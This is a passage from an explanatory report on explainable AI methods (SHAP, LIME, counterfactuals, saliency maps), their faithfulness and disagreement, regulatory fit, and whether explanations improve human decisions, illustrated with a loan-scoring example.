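LIME reports how quickly the score would change. The applicant might instead want to know how much each input contributed to the score she received. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a way to calculate this, called SHAP. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. For the loan, the players are the inputs, and SHAP divides the gap between her score and the average score, 2.5 − 3.9 = −1.4, among them.

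For a linear model whose inputs vary independently, each share is the input's weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average:

- Income: 0.5 × (4 − 5) = −0.5
- Missed payments: −1.5 × (1 − 0.4) = −0.9

The two shares add up to exactly −1.4. This is a feature attribution, and it assigns a larger share to the missed payment than to her income.

The result depends on the comparison group, which the bank chooses. Suppose the bank compares her only with approved borrowers, who on average earn €70,000 and have missed 0.1 payments. Her income now accounts for −1.5 and her missed payment for −1.35, so income becomes the main reason even though the model and the application have not changed. An explanation that lists Shapley values without naming the comparison group is therefore incomplete.

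For models in general, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, where s is the number of inputs in S and n is the total number of inputs. The last bracket is the change in the score when input i joins S. To calculate it, the program needs v(S), the score based only on the inputs in S, with the rest "removed".

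The bank's model needs a number for every input, so an input cannot simply be left out. Lundberg and Lee treat a removed input as unknown and use the model's average score for people who match the applicant on the remaining inputs. In practice, programs often simplify this by filling in values from all applicants, as if the inputs were unrelated.

The shortcut can change the result. Suppose people who earn €40,000 have missed 0.6 payments on average, instead of 0.4. Under the strict definition, learning the applicant's income alone lowers her expected score from 3.9 to 3.1, because a low income also makes missed payments more likely. Under the shortcut, her expected score falls only to 3.4. The strict definition attributes part of the effect of a missed payment to income. The shortcut avoids this, but it may require scoring people who cannot exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years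 in the same job.

### Why Shapley values average over orderings

In the loan formula, a missed payment costs 1.5 points whatever the applicant earns. Suppose the bank's records show that people with higher incomes usually catch up after missing a payment, so the bank adds a term that softens the penalty for them:

Score = 2 + 0.5 × income − 1.5 × missed payments + 0.1 × income × missed payments

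The applicant now scores 2.9, which is still a refusal. If income and missed payments vary independently, the average score is 4.1, leaving a gap of −1.2 to explain. The program starts from the average applicant and fills in the real values one at a time. With this formula, each input's share depends on the order in which the values are filled in.

| Order | Income's share | Missed payment's share | Total |
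|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.2 |
| Missed payment first | −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.2 |
| Average of the two (Shapley values) | −0.57 | −0.63 | −1.2 |

If income comes first, the program evaluates the missed payment at her own income, where the penalty is harsher. If the missed payment comes first, the program evaluates it at the average income of €50,000, and the two inputs appear equally responsible. The application gives no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. The factorials in the general formula give the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i.

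Lundberg and Lee also prove that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The average score plus all the shares must equal the actual score, an absent input must get no share, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every combination. The proof is a good reason to prefer SHAP to a method with arbitrary weights, and Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual weights can violate the first or third condition. But Biecek and Samek observe that LIME's developers started with a different list of desirable properties, which LIME satisfies. Biecek and Samek conclude that no single method is best, because methods often explain slightly different things.

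Calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical because each extra input doubles the number of sets. Two inputs form four sets, but twenty form more than a million. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every model. Programs therefore estimate the values. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear formula much as LIME does, but uses weights that make the coefficients Shapley values. Tree SHAP works faster by using the structure of tree-based models. For a linear model with independent inputs, each value takes one subtraction and one multiplication.

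### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest approval

An applicant who plans to try again may care less about blame than about what would have to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling her about the closest application that the bank would have approved. Their program leaves the model alone and searches for an altered application x′ by solving

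min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the altered application's score f(x′) is from the target y′, which here is 3. The second part, d, measures how far the altered application is from the real one, x. The program raises λ step by step, increasing the penalty for missing the target, until the score is close enough. It repeats the search from several random starting points and may find several answers.

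Under the original formula, the refused applicant would have scored exactly 3 with an income of €50,000, and 4 with no missed payment. The bank would have approved her in either case.

A program that follows the formula literally might not find these answers. It could return two-thirds of a missed payment, which also gives a score of 3. If the bank requires whole numbers and the program tries zero missed payments, it may then lower her income to €20,000, because the squared term penalizes a score above the target as much as one below it. The bank would need to rewrite that term to penalize only scores below the target.

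The measure of distance causes another difficulty. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's typical spread, its median absolute deviation, so that euros and missed payments become comparable. They then add up the results, which tends to produce answers that alter only a few inputs. This fails for the loan because, if applicants have missed 0.4 payments on average, at least 60% have missed none, so the typical spread is zero and the program cannot divide by it. They describe their measure only as a sensible first choice, to be adapted to the task. The bank would have to pick another scale, and its choice would determine whether earning more or missing no payment counted as the smaller change, so it would be better to tell the applicant about both.

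Wachter and colleagues ran into the first of these problems in an experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. The program that computed the explanations at first produced impossible values for race, such as 0.3 and −1. Once they restricted race to 0 or 1, the explanations for black students included being white among the changes that would have given them an average predicted score. This is useless as advice, but it is strong evidence that the network's predictions depended on race, and they could find it without inspecting the network's 941 weights.

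The method also treats the inputs as independent. If an applicant changes jobs to earn €50,000, the bank's real model may lower her score because her employment record is now short. Rudin adds that the smallest change in the inputs may not be the easiest for a particular person to make, and that the bank's data may not show which change is easier.

The calculation usually takes little computing power, since the search can use the same optimisation software that trains a neural network. The bank can check each answer by running the altered application through the model. If the model approves it, the explanation is true of that model, although the bank may have changed its model by the time the applicant reapplies.

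### Attributions and counterfactuals can point in opposite directions

For the refused applicant, the missed payment has a larger negative attribution (−0.9) than her income (−0.5). But raising her income would have been enough on its own to change the decision, and she can still do that, while the missed payment can't be undone. Someone who used the larger attribution to decide what to change would focus on the wrong factor.

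The difference is greater for an applicant who earns €120,000 and has missed four payments. Under the original formula she scores 2, and the bank refuses her. Compared with the average applicant's, her income adds 3.5 points and her missed payments subtract 5.4, so an attribution lists income in her favour. But an income of €140,000 would have raised her score to 3, so a counterfactual explanation could be that the bank would have accepted her if she had earned €20,000 more. Both explanations are correct, because the attribution explains why her score differs from the average, while the counterfactual identifies a change that would have reversed the decision.

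### Heatmaps for images

Programs that explain image models often produce a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture, because a list of individual pixels would mean little to a radiologist. Grad-CAM is a widely used method for doing this. *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025) describes how it uses the later layers of an image network, which detect larger patterns and their locations. The program takes an image and a possible label, such as "tumour", and measures how strongly those patterns affect the score for that label. It then colours the regions that affect the score most. This takes little more than one extra pass through the network.

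The radiologist learns which region was important but not how the model used it. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a husky. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so neither map could explain why the network chose the dog. People who demonstrate such methods often show only the map for the correct label, which may lead viewers to trust both the map and the model too much.

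### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin thinks that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that a post hoc explanation that matched its model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader cannot tell whether their own case is in the 10% where the two disagree.

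Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms will contain an error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current offence, and a judge who cannot see the calculation may not know to consider it separately. The three CORELS rules use only age, sex and earlier offences, but were about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data.

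The COMPAS example supports Rudin's argument less than it seems to. By her account, experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if the company published it. The example therefore shows that a secret model can be unnecessary, but it is little evidence about complex models that learn from data.

Rudin's stronger evidence concerns accuracy. She calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the data are tables of meaningful inputs such as income. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The researchers gained far more by using the results to find and correct faults in the data, which is easier with a readable model.

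Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stricter rule would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker one would require an organisation that introduced an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable alternatives were. Rudin says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model, though she accepts that one may exist.

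### How much accuracy do interpretable models lose?

The usual reply is that some problems are too complicated for a model that people can read. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field, a trade-off between accuracy and readability can appear when the underlying pattern is complex and there are enough varied data to learn it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs. An analyst could still plot the extra term in the loan formula on one chart because it combined only two inputs, but nobody could read hundreds of charts that each combined five.

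For tabular data, research comparing neural networks with additive models supports Rudin's position. Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that compared the two on 430 datasets and found that neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more inputs, but this advantage shrank over time. Many of the papers left out details such as the size of the network, so it is hard to tell how well the researchers tuned their models.

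But boosted trees, which add up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, generally beat neural networks of this kind on tables. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared sixteen kinds of model, including an additive one called the Explainable Boosting Machine, on 51 carefully chosen datasets. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, the additive model scored 1,292 and the best model 1,569. With that gap, the best model should beat the additive one on about 83% of datasets.

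A win can be narrow, so the size of the errors matters too. Erickson and colleagues also measured how far each model fell short of the best method on each dataset. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines this measure as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the model's, averaged over all datasets. The figure was 14.4% for the additive model and 6.4% for the top-rated one, so the top-rated model's errors were very roughly 9% smaller. If an additive model ranked the good borrower below the bad one in 20% of pairs, a 9% cut would reduce that to about 18%. A large bank would notice the difference in its losses, but many people might accept it in return for decisions they could check.

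A real bank could lose more or less accuracy by using the additive model. The tested version combined several differently tuned copies, and a single copy that a loan officer could read might do worse. Erickson and colleagues also left out data that change over time, as loan records do, so the ranking may not hold after a recession.

The strongest models have since improved. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report by the developer of one of the competing models, ranks 41 methods on 98 datasets for classification, a type of task that includes predicting who will repay a loan. The top-ranked method is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance on many tables. On the report's ratings, a tuned linear model, the kind closest to a scorecard, should beat the best-rated boosted trees on about 22% of datasets and the top model on about 7%. Linear models are simpler than additive ones,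 so these figures overstate what a bank would lose by choosing a readable model. They are still strong evidence that more complex models sometimes predict better on tabular data.

Researchers are also trying to build networks that are both accurate and readable. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a network that matched boosted trees on two datasets and did slightly worse on a third. These results are encouraging, but they come from the network's developers and cover only a few datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that evidence on how interpretable models compare even with one another is still limited.

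For image models, the reported loss of accuracy from interpretability can be very small. *IViT* (2026) presents an interpretable network for recognising skin diseases that was right 93.80% of the time, against 94.01% for an ordinary version. However, the network is interpretable in a weaker sense than a scorecard, whose calculation an applicant can follow. The developers restricted which features the network could use so that a person could compare the features behind two diagnoses, but nobody can follow the calculation from the pixels to those features. This is also one study of one task, so it cannot show how much accuracy interpretable image models lose in general.

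The evidence supports Rudin's weaker rule better than a complete ban on opaque models. The loss varies so much between datasets that a bank can't estimate its own from a general figure, but it can easily measure it by training an additive model on its own records. If the difference is negligible, the bank will struggle to justify the opaque model to a refused applicant. If the difference is large, the regulator at least knows what the bank gains by using the opaque model.

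### Which method suits which law

The laws described earlier do not prescribe a method, but some methods fit them much better than others.

| What the law asks for | Closest method | What the organisation must add |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data | Interpretable model, or Shapley values with a counterfactual | The comparison group, in plain words |
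| US credit law: the specific principal reasons for a refusal | Interpretable model or Shapley values | A defensible comparison group |
| AI Act, Article 86: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Interpretable model or Shapley values, for the software's part only | How staff used the score, and their own reasons |
| AI Act, Article 14: help for an overseer in judging a particular output | Interpretable model, LIME or Shapley values | Known weaknesses of the model |
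| South Korea: the main criteria behind a result | Scorecard or additive curves | An overview of the training data |

*The matches are judgements about what each method produces. No regulator has approved them.*

The EU's Court of Justice has suggested that counterfactual explanations may be appropriate under the GDPR. Wachter and colleagues recommended them eight years earlier, when they believed the regulation contained no binding right to an explanation. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. They argued that counterfactuals served all three aims, but they did not test this on applicants.

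In the loan example, counterfactuals serve the last aim best. They also help the applicant contest the decision if the missed payment was not hers, because she learns that correcting the record would have brought approval. They do less to help her understand the decision. A letter that says only "you would have qualified with an income of €50,000" is true but leaves out the missed payment, which lowered her score further. To explain what it did with her data, the bank would have to tell her more.

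American law requires a list of reasons, so attributions suit it better than counterfactuals. A counterfactual could show the woman who earns €120,000 that a higher income would have brought approval, but it would be strange to list her income as a principal reason for the refusal. However, an attribution's ranking of inputs can change with the comparison group. If a model has thirty inputs and the letter gives four reasons, the bank's choice of group could determine whether a reason appears.

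Shapley values also need to be put into plain language. Biecek and Samek point out that even SHAP and LIME can be very hard to understand without technical knowledge. A validator can work with a chart of thirty Shapley values, but the applicant needs two or three sentences. Whoever writes those sentences decides what to leave out and may introduce errors that were not in the calculation.

Article 86 requires a deployer to explain the system's role in the decision, which no explanation method can determine. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals all describe how the model arrived at its output of 2.5, but not whether the bank's software refused the applicant automatically or a loan officer read her file and agreed. The bank has to get that from its own records.

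## How an explanation can misrepresent the model

A bank can pick a sensible explanation method, run it correctly and still give an applicant the wrong idea of what its model did. She is unlikely to notice, because a letter can be plausible without being faithful. (The reasoning that language models write out raises the same problem, which a later section covers.)

Researchers have therefore looked for tests of faithfulness that don't depend on anyone's impression. They are good at exposing certain bad explanations but much worse at confirming that an explanation is right.

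### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that judging an explanation by its appearance can mislead. It compared saliency maps, which are heatmaps laid over images, with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines. The edge detector has no access to the network, yet its output closely resembled some of the maps. A radiologist who saw a neat outline of a tumour might easily believe that the network had found it.

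Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a map changes when they erase what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output end, and recomputed the map at each stage. Maps from Grad-CAM changed, as did maps of plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would alter the score. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized, so those maps did not show what the network had learned.

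Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several rounds of scrambling, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer had any relation to the original. The map looked almost the same, so a person looking at it would have missed the change.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network on them. Such a network can memorise its training images but only guess at new ones. If a method gives the same map for a network trained on real diagnoses and one trained on random diagnoses, the map cannot explain how a scan relates to a diagnosis. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with tabular data. SHAP explanations of a tumour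 classifier with 96% accuracy could be hard to tell from those of a classifier trained on random labels.

Passing the scrambling test shows only that a method's output depends on the model's weights, not that it describes the model correctly. Even a failure is less conclusive than it first seemed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images used, and that Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks built for the purpose. Still, the test takes little computation and catches methods that *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes as doing well on other measures. Developers still use it, for example to check a new image method in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

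### Deleting inputs and planting causes

Another test deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. If income mattered most to a loan model, removing it should worsen the model's predictions more than removing the lowest-ranked input. However, the model was never trained on applications without an income, so its predictions might get worse simply because the altered application is unlike its training data.

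One version of the test, called Remove and Retrain, avoids this by training a fresh model without the deleted inputs. But this is not the model that scored the applicant. The fresh model may infer roughly what she earns from her occupation and postcode, so its accuracy will barely fall even if the original model relied heavily on income. The test can show that an input carries information available nowhere else in the data, which is useful but not quite the same as showing that an explanation is faithful to the original model. It also averages over many cases, so it cannot establish whether the explanation in one person's letter is faithful. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) adds the practical objection that people often need explanations of models they have no access to and so cannot retrain.

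The most direct way to test an explanation method is to train a model on data in which only one known feature determines the label, then check whether the method identifies that feature. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images that each contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. A network could learn the task only by using that object, so a saliency map that highlighted the other one would have been wrong. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object. A bank could run a similar test by inventing loan records in which only missed payments affect repayment, training a model on them, and checking whether its explanation program identifies missed payments.

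A wrong answer here is strong evidence against a method, but a right answer is weaker evidence for it, because a method that can find one obvious cause may still fail on a real model with thirty inputs that affect one another. The bank wanted an explanation of the real model because nobody knows the true answer for it.

In medical imaging, researchers sometimes score a saliency map by how well it overlaps with a specialist's outline of the tumour. Biecek and Samek object that a mismatch may come from a flaw in the model rather than in the explanation. The outline shows what the network should have used, which may differ from what it did use. Suppose a network relies on a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. A faithful map would highlight the label and score very badly, while a map that merely traced the tumour would score very well.

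### How often methods disagree

If two explanation methods rank the inputs differently for the same decision, at least one of them is presumably wrong. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 American data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of them, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One interviewee recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one method and against refusal according to another.

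Krishna and colleagues then measured the problem, using six methods on four sets of data. There is no single rate of disagreement, because it depended heavily on the data and on what counts as agreeing:

- **Criminal records (7 inputs).** For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, there were several defendants for whom the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions.
- **Credit applications (20 inputs).** Disagreement was generally stronger than for the criminal records, perhaps because there were more inputs to put in order.
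- **News articles.** In most comparisons, two methods put fewer than one in ten of their top eleven words in the same position.
- **Photographs.** LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which large regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). Two gradient methods that ranked individual pixels hardly agreed at all (0.001).

Explanation methods also tended to disagree at least as much about a neural network as about a simple statistical model. This is worrying because complicated models are the ones that need a separate explanation.

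But two methods can disagree even when both are faithful to the model. Suppose an applicant under the two-input loan formula from the previous section earns €10,000 and has missed one payment. LIME finds that each missed payment lowers the score by 1.5 points and each €10,000 of income raises it by 0.5, so it ranks missed payments first. SHAP compares her with the average applicant and attributes −2 to her income and −0.9 to the missed payment, so it ranks income first. Both are correct about the formula, but they measure different things, which becomes a problem when the bank has to write down her "main reason".

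The data scientists had no good way to choose. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They chose SHAP two-thirds of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it had been published, about a quarter were that LIME or SHAP is the usual choice for tabular data, and nearly a third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. The reliance on intuition is the most troubling, because if a model has learned something absurd, a faithful explanation will look absurd and a person who chooses by intuition will reject it.

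Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and only two tried to measure faithfulness. The headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore describes twelve people. The sample is too small to give the exact percentage much weight, but nothing in the tests described above suggests that the twelve had overlooked an obvious solution.

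### What a feature attribution cannot tell the applicant

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that when SHAP or Integrated Gradients shows that an applicant's income counted against her, she cannot safely conclude that earning more would help. An applicant who reads such an explanation will probably draw that conclusion.

The theorem covers every method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness is SHAP's rule that the inputs' shares add up to the gap between a score and the average score. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on that input's effect. People trust SHAP partly because it has both properties.

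Two banks could each tell a loan applicant who earns €40,000 that income accounts for −0.5 of her score. At the first bank, the score rises steadily with income. At the second, it dips between €40,000 and €45,000, because a few past borrowers in that range happened to default, and rises after that. A pay rise of €3,000 would raise her score at the first bank and lower it at the second. The attribution is the same at both because it compares her with average applicants and hardly reflects how the score changes just above her own income.

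Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs always exist if three conditions hold. The input must vary continuously around her value, the comparison group must include people outside the small range she is asking about, and the model must be of a flexible type, such as a neural network of reasonable size but not a linear scorecard. Under these conditions, no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at determining whether more income would raise or lower her score, or whether income matters at all near her current value.

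This result covers the worst case, so real models might behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behavior near the person's data, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better on images.

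The theorem does not show that SHAP's calculations are wrong. A share of −0.5 is still a true statement about how she compares with the average, which may be what a law means by "principal reasons". But advice about what she should change does not follow from it. A better way to find out what would happen if she earned more is to change the income and run the model again. For a model with ten inputs and an output that cannot jump suddenly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that roughly 20,000 runs, a small number for a computer, would be enough to detect whether a 5% change in those inputs could move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms.

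### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended these limits to other kinds of explanation. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation reveals about the model behind it. They start with all the models that could have produced a given decision, then remove those that would have come with a different explanation. They call the explanation uninformative if the remaining models are as varied and complex as the original set.

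By this standard, gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative about smooth models in general, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited size. These explanations become informative if the reader knows that the model is simple or changes only gradually. Gradients also become informative if they come with a guarantee that the explanation holds for similar cases. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her with an income of €50,000. She cannot tell what would happen at €55,000 unless she knows that more income never lowers the score.

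Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person to an explanation of the main elements of one decision. A counterfactual can give her true and useful information about that decision even if it reveals almost nothing about the model as a whole. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far when they find it "hard to imagine" that current methods could satisfy the article. Their practical suggestion is still good, and a bank could easily follow it by adding a sentence such as "a higher income never counts against you", provided it had built the model to make that true.

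Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied what happens when a company retrains the same kind of model on the same data. Training is partly random, so if two inputs largely duplicate each other, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, one version of the model may rely on the first and the next version on the second. SHAP's ranking of the two inputs can then reverse, even though it describes each version correctly. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and proves that no method can always rank every input, be faithful to the model, and give the same ranking after retraining.

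Their remedy is to train 25 or more models, average the SHAP values and report a tie where two inputs cannot be separated. They are promoting their own method, and their survey covers rankings of inputs across whole datasets, so it does not show how often one applicant's reasons would change. The remedy is also legally weak, because the EU's Court of Justice requires a company to explain the procedure it "actually applied", and a bank that averages SHAP values over 25 models has applied only one of those models to the applicant. The average is probably the better answer for a developer who wants to know which inputs matter in general.

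### When the lender chooses the explanation

So far the bank has been trying to explain its model honestly, but it may not always want to. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a company and a group of doctors improving a diagnostic tool together, from adversarial ones, where the person explaining and the person receiving the explanation want different things. For example, a refused applicant may want grounds to challenge the bank, which would prefer to send her a letter without any.

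Bordt and colleagues argue that decisions by a complicated model have no single true explanation that a judge could compare with the bank's letter. This makes the bank's conflict of interest matter more. The explanation depends on the method, its settings, the comparison group and the exact shape of the model, and the bank can choose among several reasonable options for each. Nobody can show that its choice was wrong, so it can choose the explanation that suits it and still follow good practice.

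Their experiments suggest that there are many explanations to choose from. On a public set of German credit records, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one model also worked for another that was about as accurate and had reached the same decision. A bank that refused her could therefore give true advice about her savings, her employment or the size of the loan, and leave out factors it didn't want to discuss.

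Researchers have also shown that a company can deliberately make a model's explanations look harmless when its behaviour is not. But Bordt and colleagues' argument is stronger because it does not depend on the bank being dishonest. An ordinary legal department that prefers the safer of two defensible letters will produce much the same result.

The argument assumes that the two sides' interests are more opposed than they often are. A bank loses money when it turns away a good borrower because of an error in her file, so it has some reason to help her find the error, though far less reason to help her find discrimination.

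### Would fixed methods or audits help?

A regulator could remove much of the bank's choice over explanations by prescribing one method, its settings and the comparison group. Bordt and colleagues argue that the explanation would still depend on the model, which the bank designs. In one of their tests, two models of similar accuracy made the same prediction for 94% of patients, yet SHAP could give quite different explanations for the same prediction. If a bank chose between two such models, an inspector would have trouble arguing that it should have used the other one.

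A fixed method would still be a considerable improvement, because the bank could no longer choose a convenient method for each applicant. It would have to change its model to change one person's reasons, and that would also change the reasons it gave everyone else. The regulator would have difficulty deciding which method to prescribe. No test identifies the right one, so the regulator would have to start by considering what the letter is for.

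Audits with access to the model are the more powerful remedy. Bordt and colleagues agree, but think such audits make explanations pointless. An auditor who can send applications to the model can test directly whether it treats men and women differently, and has no reason to rely on the bank's own explanation. Even with the source code and training data, the auditor could check that the bank had run its explanation program properly, but not that its explanation was the correct one.

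This is convincing for auditors, but it does not help the applicant, who cannot query the model and learns nothing about her own file from a finding that the bank treats men and women alike. She still needs a letter, and an auditor can do more to check it than Bordt and colleagues acknowledge. Checking a counterfactual takes a single run of the model. Shapley values take longer, but an auditor who knows the settings and the comparison group can recalculate them. The auditor could not prove that the bank had chosen the most relevant true statement, but could catch false ones, and might notice after examining a thousand letters that none mentioned postcode.

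If society will not accept this much discretion, Bordt and colleagues propose forbidding opaque models and requiring interpretable ones. They admit they know of no research on how interpretable models fare when interests conflict. Some discretion would probably remain even with an interpretable model, since in the loan formula the main reason for the applicant's refusal depended on the comparison group. But she could see the whole sum and dispute the bank's choice of reason.

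### Explanations as a way to find faults

Biecek and Samek think researchers have put too much effort into justifying decisions to the public and too little into helping developers question their models. A developer who suspects a fault wants to find it, so there is little conflict of interest. Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations can be valuable in such settings.

An unfaithful explanation also does less harm when a developer uses it, because the developer can test it. When LIME indicated that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", its developers could delete the word and see whether the classification changed. They could rule out a false explanation in a few minutes, whereas an applicant might spend a year acting on one.

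Disagreement between explanation methods is a nuisance for someone writing a letter to an applicant, but it can be useful to a developer. Biecek and Samek compare the methods to magnifying lenses and see nothing wrong in using several. If SHAP ranks postcode highly and LIME does not, the model may treat one district differently from the rest but be insensitive to small changes in this applicant's data, which is worth investigating.

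The developer has to be more careful when an explanation shows little or no effect from an input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an input can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the output, so a low value for postcode does not prove that the model ignores it. To find out, she would have to replace the postcodes on many applications and see whether the scores change.

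## Whether explanations improve human decisions

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, whoever oversees an AI system is expected to notice when it goes wrong and overrule it. This rests on the assumption that the right information will enable them to do so. But a loan officer has only a few minutes per file, too little time to test an explanation as a developer could. In studies of thousands of people, explanations often made participants more willing to accept a system's advice but seldom made them much better at rejecting wrong advice.

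### Why trust is the wrong measure

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation made them trust a system more. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one such experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts. Counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME and another method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, people can trust a system more and still make worse decisions.

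Suppose a model scores 100 loan applications, and 80 of the scores point to the right decision. Three loan officers each review all 100, and an officer who rejects a score makes the opposite decision.

| Officer | Right scores accepted (of 80) | Wrong scores accepted (of 20) | All scores accepted | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Ben | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |
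| Carla | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

Anna and Ben accept the same number of scores, so a measure of average trust would not distinguish them. But Anna accepts 80% of both the right and the wrong scores, so her rejections are no better than random, while Ben catches 16 of the 20 errors. Carla provides no oversight because she accepts every score, yet she still makes more right decisions than Anna.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Researchers also use "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the system's. If someone values a flat at $1 million, sees a model's estimate of $1.4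 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight is 0.5. Whether the shift is good depends on whether the model was right.

If an explanation led Anna to decide as Carla does, her accuracy would rise from 68% to 80%. The bank could truthfully report that explanations had improved her decisions, even though she would now let every error through.

### Clinicians and a biased model

The clearest test of the law's assumption gave clinicians a deliberately flawed system. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge from records and chest X-rays whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure.

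Each clinician diagnosed two patients unaided and six with an AI model's ratings. The model was reasonably accurate for three of the six and biased for the other three, for example rating pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had used most.

Unaided clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. This difference of about 2.3 points between the biased model's results with and without heatmaps was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done about four points worse than with no AI.

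Unlike the misleading heatmaps described in the previous section, these showed evidence of the model's fault. When the model inferred pneumonia from age, its heatmap highlighted bone, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Some clinicians still made the wrong diagnosis. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means as well as see it. A sentence such as "this rating depends mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better, but the trial did not test one.

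The heatmaps may have had less effect because they appeared only when the model rated a diagnosis at 50 or more out of 100, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*. Clinicians therefore had no heatmap to help them question a rating that was wrongly low.

Heatmaps added little in a smaller experiment too. The 2026 review of medical imaging reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three stages. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

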